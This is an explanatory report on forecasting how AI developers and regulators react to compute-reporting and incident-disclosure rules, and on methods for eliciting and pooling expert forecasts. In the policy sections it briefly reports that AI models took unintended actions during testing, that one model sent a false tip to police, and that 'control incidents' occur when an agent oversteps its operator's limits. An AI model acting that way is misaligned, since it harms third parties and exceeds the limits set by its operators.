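# Forecasting How Developers and Regulators React to Proposed AI Disclosure and Compute-Reporting Rules

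## The reporting rules and the reactions to be forecast

Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly begun by asking the companies that build it for information. A reporting rule is a law, regulation or official code that requires AI developers to give such information to the government or the public. This information may cover the computing power they use for training, their test results or what goes wrong. Officials drafting a rule want to know whether developers will comply, resist or find a way around it, and whether legislators, courts and later administrations will leave it in place. Forecasting here means assigning a probability to each of those events before it happens and checking afterwards whether it did. The methods are decades old, but none of the rules described below predates 2023.

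In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed an early reporting rule that would require companies to report on their largest AI projects every quarter. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned one within six months, or was acquiring a computing cluster above a set size. The bureau would then send questions about the training work, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. The company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

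The notice gave officials at the bureau little basis for forecasting how companies would react. The bureau put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15", a wide range for an agency that had sent likely developers a mandatory survey that January. It estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. It also described these companies as well-resourced, so the paperwork alone was unlikely to make any of them fight the rule. They might have fought it to protect trade secrets, as the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. They might also have disputed the bureau's legal authority, which rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about keeping the defense industry supplied.

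The bureau never issued a final rule. The proposal carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. Donald Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks after the comment period closed, and he revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office. The official would have needed to forecast the election as well as the behavior of up to 15 companies, and the election result made the forecast about the companies irrelevant.

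### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. The laws are written in terms of this total, but the abbreviation is easy to misread as operations *per second*, which is a measure of a machine's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI rules and codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expands it that way.

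For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and learning from the error takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

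That example falls between the two most important compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP, and the American rules mostly use 10^26, a figure they take from Executive Order 14110. The way operations are counted can determine whether a model crosses either threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal specified that a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations; a developer who counted it as one would halve its total. The proposal also had a separate threshold for computing clusters, which was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days. At 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, it would take about a month to perform 10^26.

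Drafters like compute thresholds because developers can work out before training whether a rule will apply, and because small firms fall far below them. The thresholds also become outdated quickly. When the Commerce Department published its proposal, it believed that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it expected both the number of covered companies and the threshold to change. Only the developer knows exactly how much compute a model used. Forecasters have to estimate it from model size, data and hardware, and companies often disclose none of these.

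### What the rules require and where they stand

CSIS found four duties that recur across the nine frameworks it reviewed: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risk. Most of the frameworks also require incident reports. They differ much more on scope. The American bills typically define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

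| Rule | What it requires | Who it covers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) and the Commerce Department's proposal (2024) | Quarterly notice of large training runs and clusters; answers on security and red-team tests | US persons above 10^26 FLOP per run, or with a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Trump revoked the order in January 2025; no final rule |
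| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and risk assessments; incident reports, with deadlines that depend on severity | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
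| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar core duties, plus mandatory third-party evaluation | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Approved by June 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Notice to the European Commission; risk assessment, security and incident reports | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
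| US pre-release access (June 2026 order) | Up to 30 days' government access before release | Companies that take part | Voluntary |
| US Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six signatory companies | Voluntary |
| US incident notification (October 2026) | "Immediate" disclosure and repair of harm | All AI companies, according to the White House | Demand without a stated penalty |

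California's law has become the American template, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills pending. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the basis for it, and public bodies checking the claims. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Much remains unsettled a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

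In Europe, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. This is the closest rule now in force to the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's duty to report serious incidents may be narrower than it looks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that serious events could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose.

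The federal position in the United States is harder to pin down because it changed several times within a year. A December 2025 order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Attorney General's memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". In June, another order asked companies for early access to new models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reads this as a sharp change of direction. The details were final by August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

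On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment allows for later legislation, with the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) the same day, the order from which federal documents now take the term "Super Intelligence" for advanced AI.

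Ten days later, shortly after Anthropic told the government about unintended actions by its models during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced what news reports called a mandate. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the force's full statement, which says, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The demand is genuine, but the statement cites no statute, does not define an incident, gives no deadline beyond "immediately" and names no penalty. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior. It is doubtful that a company that ignored the statement would be breaking any law.

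Later events point the same way. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force held its first formal meeting in mid-October and is working to a deadline. The force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined the federal standards and cybersecurity agencies in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In mid-November the force reportedly urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for 12 months to encourage them to report incidents. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the site of Emergent, a software vendor. If the post is right, the October demand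 had become an incentive within five weeks.

A candidate rule is a reporting rule that someone has proposed but no government has adopted in final form. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one that would make companies disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

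### Reactions that can be forecast

A reaction is an observable act by a developer or a public body in response to a reporting rule. Private opinions are not reactions.

Developers usually start by lobbying while the text can still change. According to CSIS, New York's legislators took mandatory third-party evaluation out of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, after heavy pushback from industry. Developers can also sign a voluntary code, as 20 companies did with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Once a rule applies, they can comply fully or do the least that the wording permits, and these may differ greatly under a law like SB 53, where each company writes its own safety framework. They can also redesign a product, for instance by ending a training run just short of the threshold, sue, or stop offering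 the model wherever the rule applies.

Public bodies can adopt a candidate rule, amend it or delay its start. Once it is in force, they can enforce it or never fine anyone under it. A higher level of government can override, or pre-empt, the rule. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, and the Trump administration has since pursued the same end through litigation and conditions on federal funding. Public bodies can also repeal a rule, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110.

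A company can have several of these reactions to the same rule. It may lobby against a bill, comply fully once it passes and sue over a single clause. Two reasonable people could look at the same record and disagree about whether the company accepted the rule, so that question is no use for forecasting.

### Turning a worry into a question

Private information is what one party knows and outside forecasters cannot observe. A developer knows its training compute, its plans for the next six months, its internal incidents and whether its lawyers are drafting a complaint. The Commerce Department's estimate of "between zero and 15" suggests how uncertain even an agency with the power to ask for such information can be.

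A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. For example, the California, New York and Illinois bills that won approval all required third-party evaluation at some stage, but only Illinois kept the requirement, so the base rate for its survival is one in three. That is a better starting point than a hunch, but three cases are very few, and the rate depends on which cases the forecaster counts as comparable. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years. A forecaster who starts from all of them will give a new bill a much lower chance of passing than one who starts from the handful that CSIS chose to compare.

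Resolution criteria are the written test that decides whether a forecast event has happened. For a question such as "Will the company report its next incident immediately?", they need to define both "incident" and "immediately." The Super Intelligence Force's reporting process is meant to take in hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The voluntary federal guidance has a narrower category, the control incident, in which an AI agent oversteps its operator's limits without instruction. Actions directed by an outside attacker do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Whether a report is immediate depends on the starting point. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which came to the company's attention in late September and the department's in early October. The delay was about a week counted from when the company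 noticed, but more than two months counted from when the model sent the tip.

A conditional forecast is the probability of a reaction if a government adopts a stated rule. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the government adopts the rule and the reaction follows. Suppose a rule has a 30 percent chance of adoption, and a developer has a 20 percent chance of suing if it is adopted. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. An official who uses 6 percent as the legal risk of adopting the rule understates that risk, which is 20 percent, by a factor of more than three.

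Forecasts of compliance "if adopted" can mislead when applied to rules that would not normally pass. According to CSIS, the heaviest state proposals failed, and the ones that became law resemble what companies already do. The rules that get adopted are therefore mostly ones developers can accept. A forecast of 90 percent compliance "if adopted" may be correct and still be a poor guide to compliance with a tougher rule that an official forces through over objections.

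With these terms, "will industry accept this rule?" can give way to questions that have answers. For the Commerce Department's proposal, an official in September 2024 might have asked:

1. Will the Bureau of Industry and Security publish, by September 30, 2025, a final rule that requires companies to report training runs above a stated compute threshold?
2. If it does, will the bureau state publicly, within 12 months of the rule taking effect, that at least five companies have filed a notification?
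3. If it does, will a developer or trade association ask a federal court, within 180 days of publication, to set the rule aside?

Question 1 resolved "no". Questions 2 and 3 were void because their condition was never met, so forecasts on them can't be scored. Even if the condition had been met, Question 2 could have resolved incorrectly. The bureau had promised to keep the filings confidential, so if every covered company had complied and the bureau had said nothing, the question would still have resolved "no".

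## How expert probabilities are elicited and combined

An official can put questions like these to a panel of experts. She then has to elicit honest probabilities, combine them into one forecast, and score it once the outcome is known. Experts who know the scoring rule will answer with it in mind, so the choice of rule affects their forecasts.

### Scoring and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

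Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, which doubles the score, so some papers use a scale from 0 to 2.

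Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". Suppose a lawyer believes that a developer will sue with probability q, but reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what she reports, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 20 percent and reports it, her expected score is 0.16. Reporting zero to look decisive or 40 percent to look cautious worsens it to 0.20. The proof assumes that she cares only about her score, which may not be true of a forecaster who gains from the decision her forecast informs.

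Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events she puts at 80 percent will happen. The Weather Bureau's forecasters were not yet well calibrated in 1950. In 85 forecasts that Brier checked, it rained only half the time when they had put the chance at 80 percent or more.

Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 80 percent will see between 14 and 18 of the events happen about five times in six, so a hit rate of 70 percent is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. If someone gives every state AI bill the base rate for such bills, the forecasts will be well calibrated but won't help distinguish one bill from another.

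The average of calibrated forecasts is not necessarily calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with two experts. One forecasts 1/3 for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 after that. The other forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. If both are calibrated, the event must happen two-thirds of the time in the first and last thirds of the period and never in the middle third. Both experts forecast 1/3 in the middle third, so an official who averaged their forecasts would also get 1/3, even though the event never happens then.

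### Questioning a panel: Delphi and IDEA

Meetings are a poor way to question experts because the most senior or most talkative person tends to set the number. People are also often overconfident, and if everyone has picked up the same mistake from the same source, nobody challenges it. Structured procedures try to limit these problems. ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares five of them by whether experts answer individually or as a group, how much they interact, and how their answers are combined.

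The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and researchers have since used it on AI policy. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. A facilitator sends back a summary, usually the median, the spread and some of the arguments, without names. The experts then revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers change little between rounds.

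Delphi's anonymity limits the influence of dominant voices fairly well, since nobody knows which estimate came from a former commissioner. Delphi does less to reduce overconfidence, although seeing a wide spread of answers may make some experts reconsider. It can also make shared errors worse. An expert who learns that the median is 80 percent has a reason to move towards it even if she has learned nothing new about the developer, and the resulting agreement looks like confirmation.

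*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of language models on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from another benchmark. When every model in a panel read the same documents, discussion mostly reinforced the view they already shared. The researchers then gave half the documents to the whole panel and divided the rest among its members, who exchanged arguments and cited documents but never saw each other's probabilities. This system's Brier scores were 13 and 18 percent better than those of the strongest alternative, and removing the private documents eliminated most of the benefit of discussion. Human panels probably herd less, because people differ more than copies of one model do. Still, giving panelists different documents takes little effort. For example, one could read the company's regulatory filings while another reads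 its lobbying record.

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private answers but lets the experts talk. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, present it for conservation and natural resource management, where officials often have to act without good data. For a yes-or-no question it runs like this:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best guess.
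2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts compare evidence and interpretations.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, usually a plain average.

The discussion is for sharing evidence and catching misreadings, and the experts do not have to agree. For example, two experts might start the clock for an "immediate" report at different moments, and no formula for combining their estimates can fix that afterwards. Asking for the low and high values before the best guess is meant to counter overconfidence by making experts consider how they could be wrong. A persuasive speaker can still sway the second round of estimates, though less easily than in a meeting that has to end with one number. Discussion is unlikely to correct a false belief that all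 the experts already share.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and IDEA normally weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke thought experts should be weighted by their performance. His Classical Model treats experts as statistical hypotheses to be tested against data (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

The experts answer the main questions along with test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For AI rules, a test question might be how many companies had signed a certain code by a certain date. Experts usually give three values for each quantity: a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The truth should fall between the low and high values nine times in ten.

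The analyst then computes two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as bad as the expert's if her stated probabilities were right. If seven of ten true values fall outside her 90 percent ranges, that probability is about nine in a million. The information score rises as she concentrates her probabilities more narrowly. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff. Before scaling, an expert with an accuracy of 0.5 and an information score of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while a more narrowly focused expert with scores of 0.001 and 3 gets 0.003.

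The classical model addresses overconfidence more directly than the other procedures, and this seems to be needed. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. The model weights experts by their performance on test questions and ignores seniority. It does not correct for shared error, because experts who do well on the test questions can still have the same blind spot about the real one.

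As expected, Cooke's weights did well on the questions used to set them, beating equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. For a harder test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 percent of the test questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, down from 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

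On the held-out questions, Cooke's weights scored only about 75 percent as high as equal weights on statistical accuracy, but performed better overall because their ranges were about twice as informative. The better choice depends on the official. One who fears being surprised by a lawsuit may prefer the wider, more reliable ranges that equal weights produce.

Critics have doubted the advantage of Cooke's weights since 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time and found that they did better in only 9 of 14 studies. A later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test. Suppose a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. The experts get equal weight, and their combined probability is 0.5. If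 one tail is left out, the expert who favors heads gets four times the other's weight, so the combined probability of tails on the omitted toss falls to 0.32. The objection is fair, though it comes from the method's inventor and a co-author. The answers to the real questions in these studies seldom become known, so nearly all the evidence concerns the test questions, and neither side can fix this.

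### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract "the developer signs the code by June 30" trades at 62 cents, the market's probability is roughly 62 percent. A trader who thinks the probability is 75 percent expects to make 13 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes up the price. To make the forecast conditional on the government adopting a rule, the operator cancels all trades and returns the money if the rule is never adopted.

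Few people will trade on an obscure reporting rule, so a seller may find no buyer. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price:

price of "yes" = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, and b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and no contracts sold, the price is 50 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is at least 60 percent can buy about 41 "yes" contracts for $22, which moves the price to 60 cents. The operator can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69, which is effectively what it pays for the forecast.

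Traders in prediction markets can stay anonymous, so their rank matters little, but their money matters a good deal. In a small market, one rich and stubborn trader can keep the price wrong for some time. Overconfident traders tend to lose money and with it their influence. Markets have an advantage over questionnaires when someone spots a shared error, because that person can profit by correcting it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found this pattern in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where simple averaging helped almost entirely by canceling random noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and drew more information from the participants.

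### Pooling three forecasts

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose three experts put the chance that a developer will sign a code at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The simplest method is to take the mean, which is 0.75.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so the three forecasts become 1.5, 3 and 9. Their product is 40.5 and its cube root is 3.43, which converts back to a probability of 3.43 / 4.43, or 0.77. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds (log odds), and it gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1.

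Extremizing pushes the pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1, usually by multiplying the log odds by a factor greater than one. Here the pooled log odds are ln 3.43 = 1.23. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86.

| Pooling rule | Forecast | Brier score if the developer signs | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
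| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Extremizing worsens a forecast's score much more when the forecast is wrong than it improves the score when the forecast is right. Moving from 0.77 to 0.86 improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above the midpoint, about 82 percent, and the official cannot tell from this calculation whether it is.

### When extremizing is justified

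Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why a group's forecast can reasonably be more extreme than its average member's. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle, because a forecast that should be 0.95 can be too low by a lot but too high by only 0.05. Second, sensible forecasters make less extreme forecasts because they know they are missing evidence. If their colleagues have that evidence, the group knows more than any one forecast reflects.

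Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with two coins, one fair and one two-headed. Somebody picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right pooled forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice and the right forecast is 4/5, which extremizes the reports by a factor of two. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both.

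What matters, then, is how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the model that Satopää and colleagues build on this idea, if each of N forecasters has a small part of all the relevant evidence, and any two share a fraction λ of what they have, the typical factor is about

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The model uses a scale slightly different from log odds. Three experts with no shared evidence would need a factor of about 3, and three who share half their evidence would need the 1.5 in the example above. If they share all their evidence (λ = 1), the factor is 1 and their combined forecast should not be extremized.

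Experts forecasting what an AI developer will do often rely on mostly the same evidence. Suppose the company has published a statement that it "supports the goals of the code", and all three experts have based their forecasts of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on it. Extremizing to 0.86 would count the statement more than once, and if the company was only being polite, all three experts would be wrong for the same reason. The case for 0.86 would be much stronger if one expert had spoken to the company's lawyers, another had studied which codes it signed before, and the third knew what compliance would cost.

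Tests on real questions mostly favor extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues collected forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people, and their extremizing formula beat several widely used alternatives (*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, 2014). Baron and colleagues used the first year of a similar tournament, with 80 two-option questions. For forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert, the best extremizing factor for the mean forecast was 2.43, which cut the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert, the best factor was 3.08, which cut the score from 0.196 to 0.139, a better result than the experts' extremized forecasts achieved.

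The main criticism is that researchers chose these factors after they knew the outcomes. A factor that fits one set of questions may not fit another. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) notes that estimates from the 69-event study ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. He therefore tried a factor that needs no fitting, derived from a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, which is about 1.73 for large groups. He compared it with other rules on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

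| Rule, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized by 1.55 (fitted to these questions) | 0.111 |
| The same, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 |
| The same factor, measured from a 36% base rate | 0.106 |

The unfitted factor did as well as the fitted one, which addresses much of the criticism, at least for Metaculus. But extremizing brought only small gains. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.116, nearly three times as much as extremizing did. An official with limited time should probably ask her panel to update its forecasts before she adjusts how they are combined.

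The best result in the table came from extremizing forecasts away from the base rate of 36 percent rather than away from 50 percent, although Sevilla knew that base rate only in hindsight. The choice of reference point can reverse the direction of the adjustment. If 90 percent of comparable companies had signed comparable codes, the panel's 0.77 would mean that it thought this developer less likely to sign than those companies were. Extremizing by 1.5 away from the base rate would then lower the forecast to 0.68, while extremizing away from 50 percent would raise it to 0.86. The base rate for AI codes is itself a guess because there are so few past cases, so a small panel whose members follow the same news is safer using the geometric mean with little or no extremizing.

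An official who doesn't know how much her experts' evidence overlaps can ask them to predict one another's estimates. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show that one such question can be enough in a simple case. Suppose three experts estimate how many more companies than usual will sign a code. They have all seen the same news, which points to 4 more, and each has a private clue, worth +1, −2 and +3. They report 5, 2 and 7. The mean is 4.7, but the full evidence adds up to 4 + 1 − 2 + 3 = 6. If the official asks the first expert what the second will report, he has only the shared news to go by and answers 4. She subtracts 4 from each report to find the private clues, then adds them to the shared 4 to get 6. Real experts can't separate their evidence so cleanly, but their predictions of one another's estimates would still give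 a rough idea of how much evidence they share.

### Questions that may never have an answer

The Brier score, Cooke's weights and markets all need outcomes. Some of the things officials most want to know may never produce one, such as whether a company really follows the safety framework it published. In that case Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes scoring experts against one another. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. An answer earns

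ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score for the accuracy of the predictions gives people a reason to make them honestly.

Suppose 40 percent of a large panel say that the company does not follow its framework, but the panelists predicted, on average, that only 25 percent would say so. Those who gave that answer each score ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60 percent, whose answer was predicted to have a 75 percent share, each score ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than the panel predicted.

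This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who doubts the company will expect more doubters than her trusting colleagues do. Their lower guesses about the number of doubters pull down the average prediction, so she expects doubt to be more common than the group predicts, even if she is sure it is a minority view. Prelec proved that each person maximizes her expected score by answering truthfully when everyone else does.

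The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same background beliefs, update them rationally and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion. In a small panel, one person can change an answer's score from negative to positive. For example, if ten people predict on average that 25 percent of the panel will choose an answer, one person switching to it can raise the actual share from 20 to 30 percent. Later versions work with much smaller groups for yes-or-no questions. It is harder to handle a former employee who knows that the company ignores its framework and that nobody else on the panel could know this. Her opinion tells her nothing about theirs, so she has less incentive to reveal it. The truth serum will also collect honest but wrong answers if the whole panel has believed the same misleading statement.

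## What theory says about forecasters and developers with private information

A developer nearly always knows things about its next move that no outside panel can find out. The former employee who knows that her company ignores its safety framework is an extreme example. Combining outsiders' forecasts in better ways cannot remove the error caused by this missing information, and the people who could remove it may have good reasons to stay silent or mislead.

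### How much outsiders lose

Suppose a law requires developers to file a report if they train a model above a compute threshold. Based on public evidence, the probability that one developer's model is above the threshold is 0.5. The developer files with probability 0.9 if it is above and never files if it is below. An outsider's best forecast of the probability of a filing is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Her expected Brier score is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 0.5.

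Someone who knows the compute total forecasts 0.9 if the model is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.045. The two results fit together like this:

outsider's expected score = insider's expected score + variance of the insider's forecasts

0.2475 = 0.045 + 0.2025

The insider's forecast is always 0.45 away from its own average, so its variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. Not knowing one number adds that amount to the outsider's expected score, and it makes up 82 percent of the total. The other 0.045 is uncertainty the insider also faces, because a developer that has to file may still fail to.

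Adding more outsiders with the same public evidence cannot close this gap. Suppose each one misreads the evidence slightly, so that her forecast typically misses 0.45 by 0.1 in a random direction. One such forecaster has an expected score of 0.2575. The mean of ten forecasts scores 0.2485, and the mean of a thousand scores 0.2475, which is the lowest score that averaging can reach. The larger panel's average would also be very stable, and an official could easily mistake that stability for a sign that the panel is well informed.

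New evidence helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose analysts estimate the compute from the model's size and the developer's hardware, and they are right about which side of the threshold it falls on 80 percent of the time. Their forecast of a filing becomes 0.72 or 0.18, depending on their estimate, and their expected score falls to about 0.175, which closes only 36 percent of the gap.

The gap is widest when the hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false. If public evidence already puts the developer above the threshold with probability 0.95, the outsider expects to score 0.124 and the insider 0.086. An official can therefore put more trust in forecasts about the largest developers, which are plainly above the threshold, than in forecasts about a company close to it. Inside knowledge also matters less for some reactions than for others. A developer knows whether it plans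 to sue, but it probably knows little more than an outside lawyer about how the judge will rule.

Developers have private information about more than compute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists other information they could report to governments, including the results of safety tests and near misses that harmed nobody. It describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and gives as an example of its effects the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which left out foundation models (the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots). The facts that would most improve a forecast of reactions to a reporting rule are often the ones the rule would make developers report, so officials have to decide on the rule before they can have those facts.

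### Asking the developer

A forecaster could ask the company what it will do. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much she could learn from the answer. It is the founding paper on what economists call cheap talk, which means statements that carry no direct penalty and that the listener cannot check.

Their model applies to a reporting rule. A developer knows what compliance would cost, while the official knows only that every figure from zero to $100 million is equally likely. She wants an accurate estimate because she will soften the rule if the cost is high. The developer wants her estimate to be $10 million too high, but no higher, perhaps because a larger figure would alarm its investors.

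She cannot trust an exact figure. If she did, a developer with a true cost of $30 million would claim $40 million. If she then subtracted $10 million from every claim, the developer would claim $50 million, and so on without end. A vaguer statement can be credible, however. Suppose "low" means a cost below $30 million and "high" means a cost between $30 million and $100 million. She estimates the cost as the midpoint of the stated range, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". A developer whose cost is exactly $30 million would like her to believe $40 million, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the words. Developers with lower costs prefer "low" and those with higher costs prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

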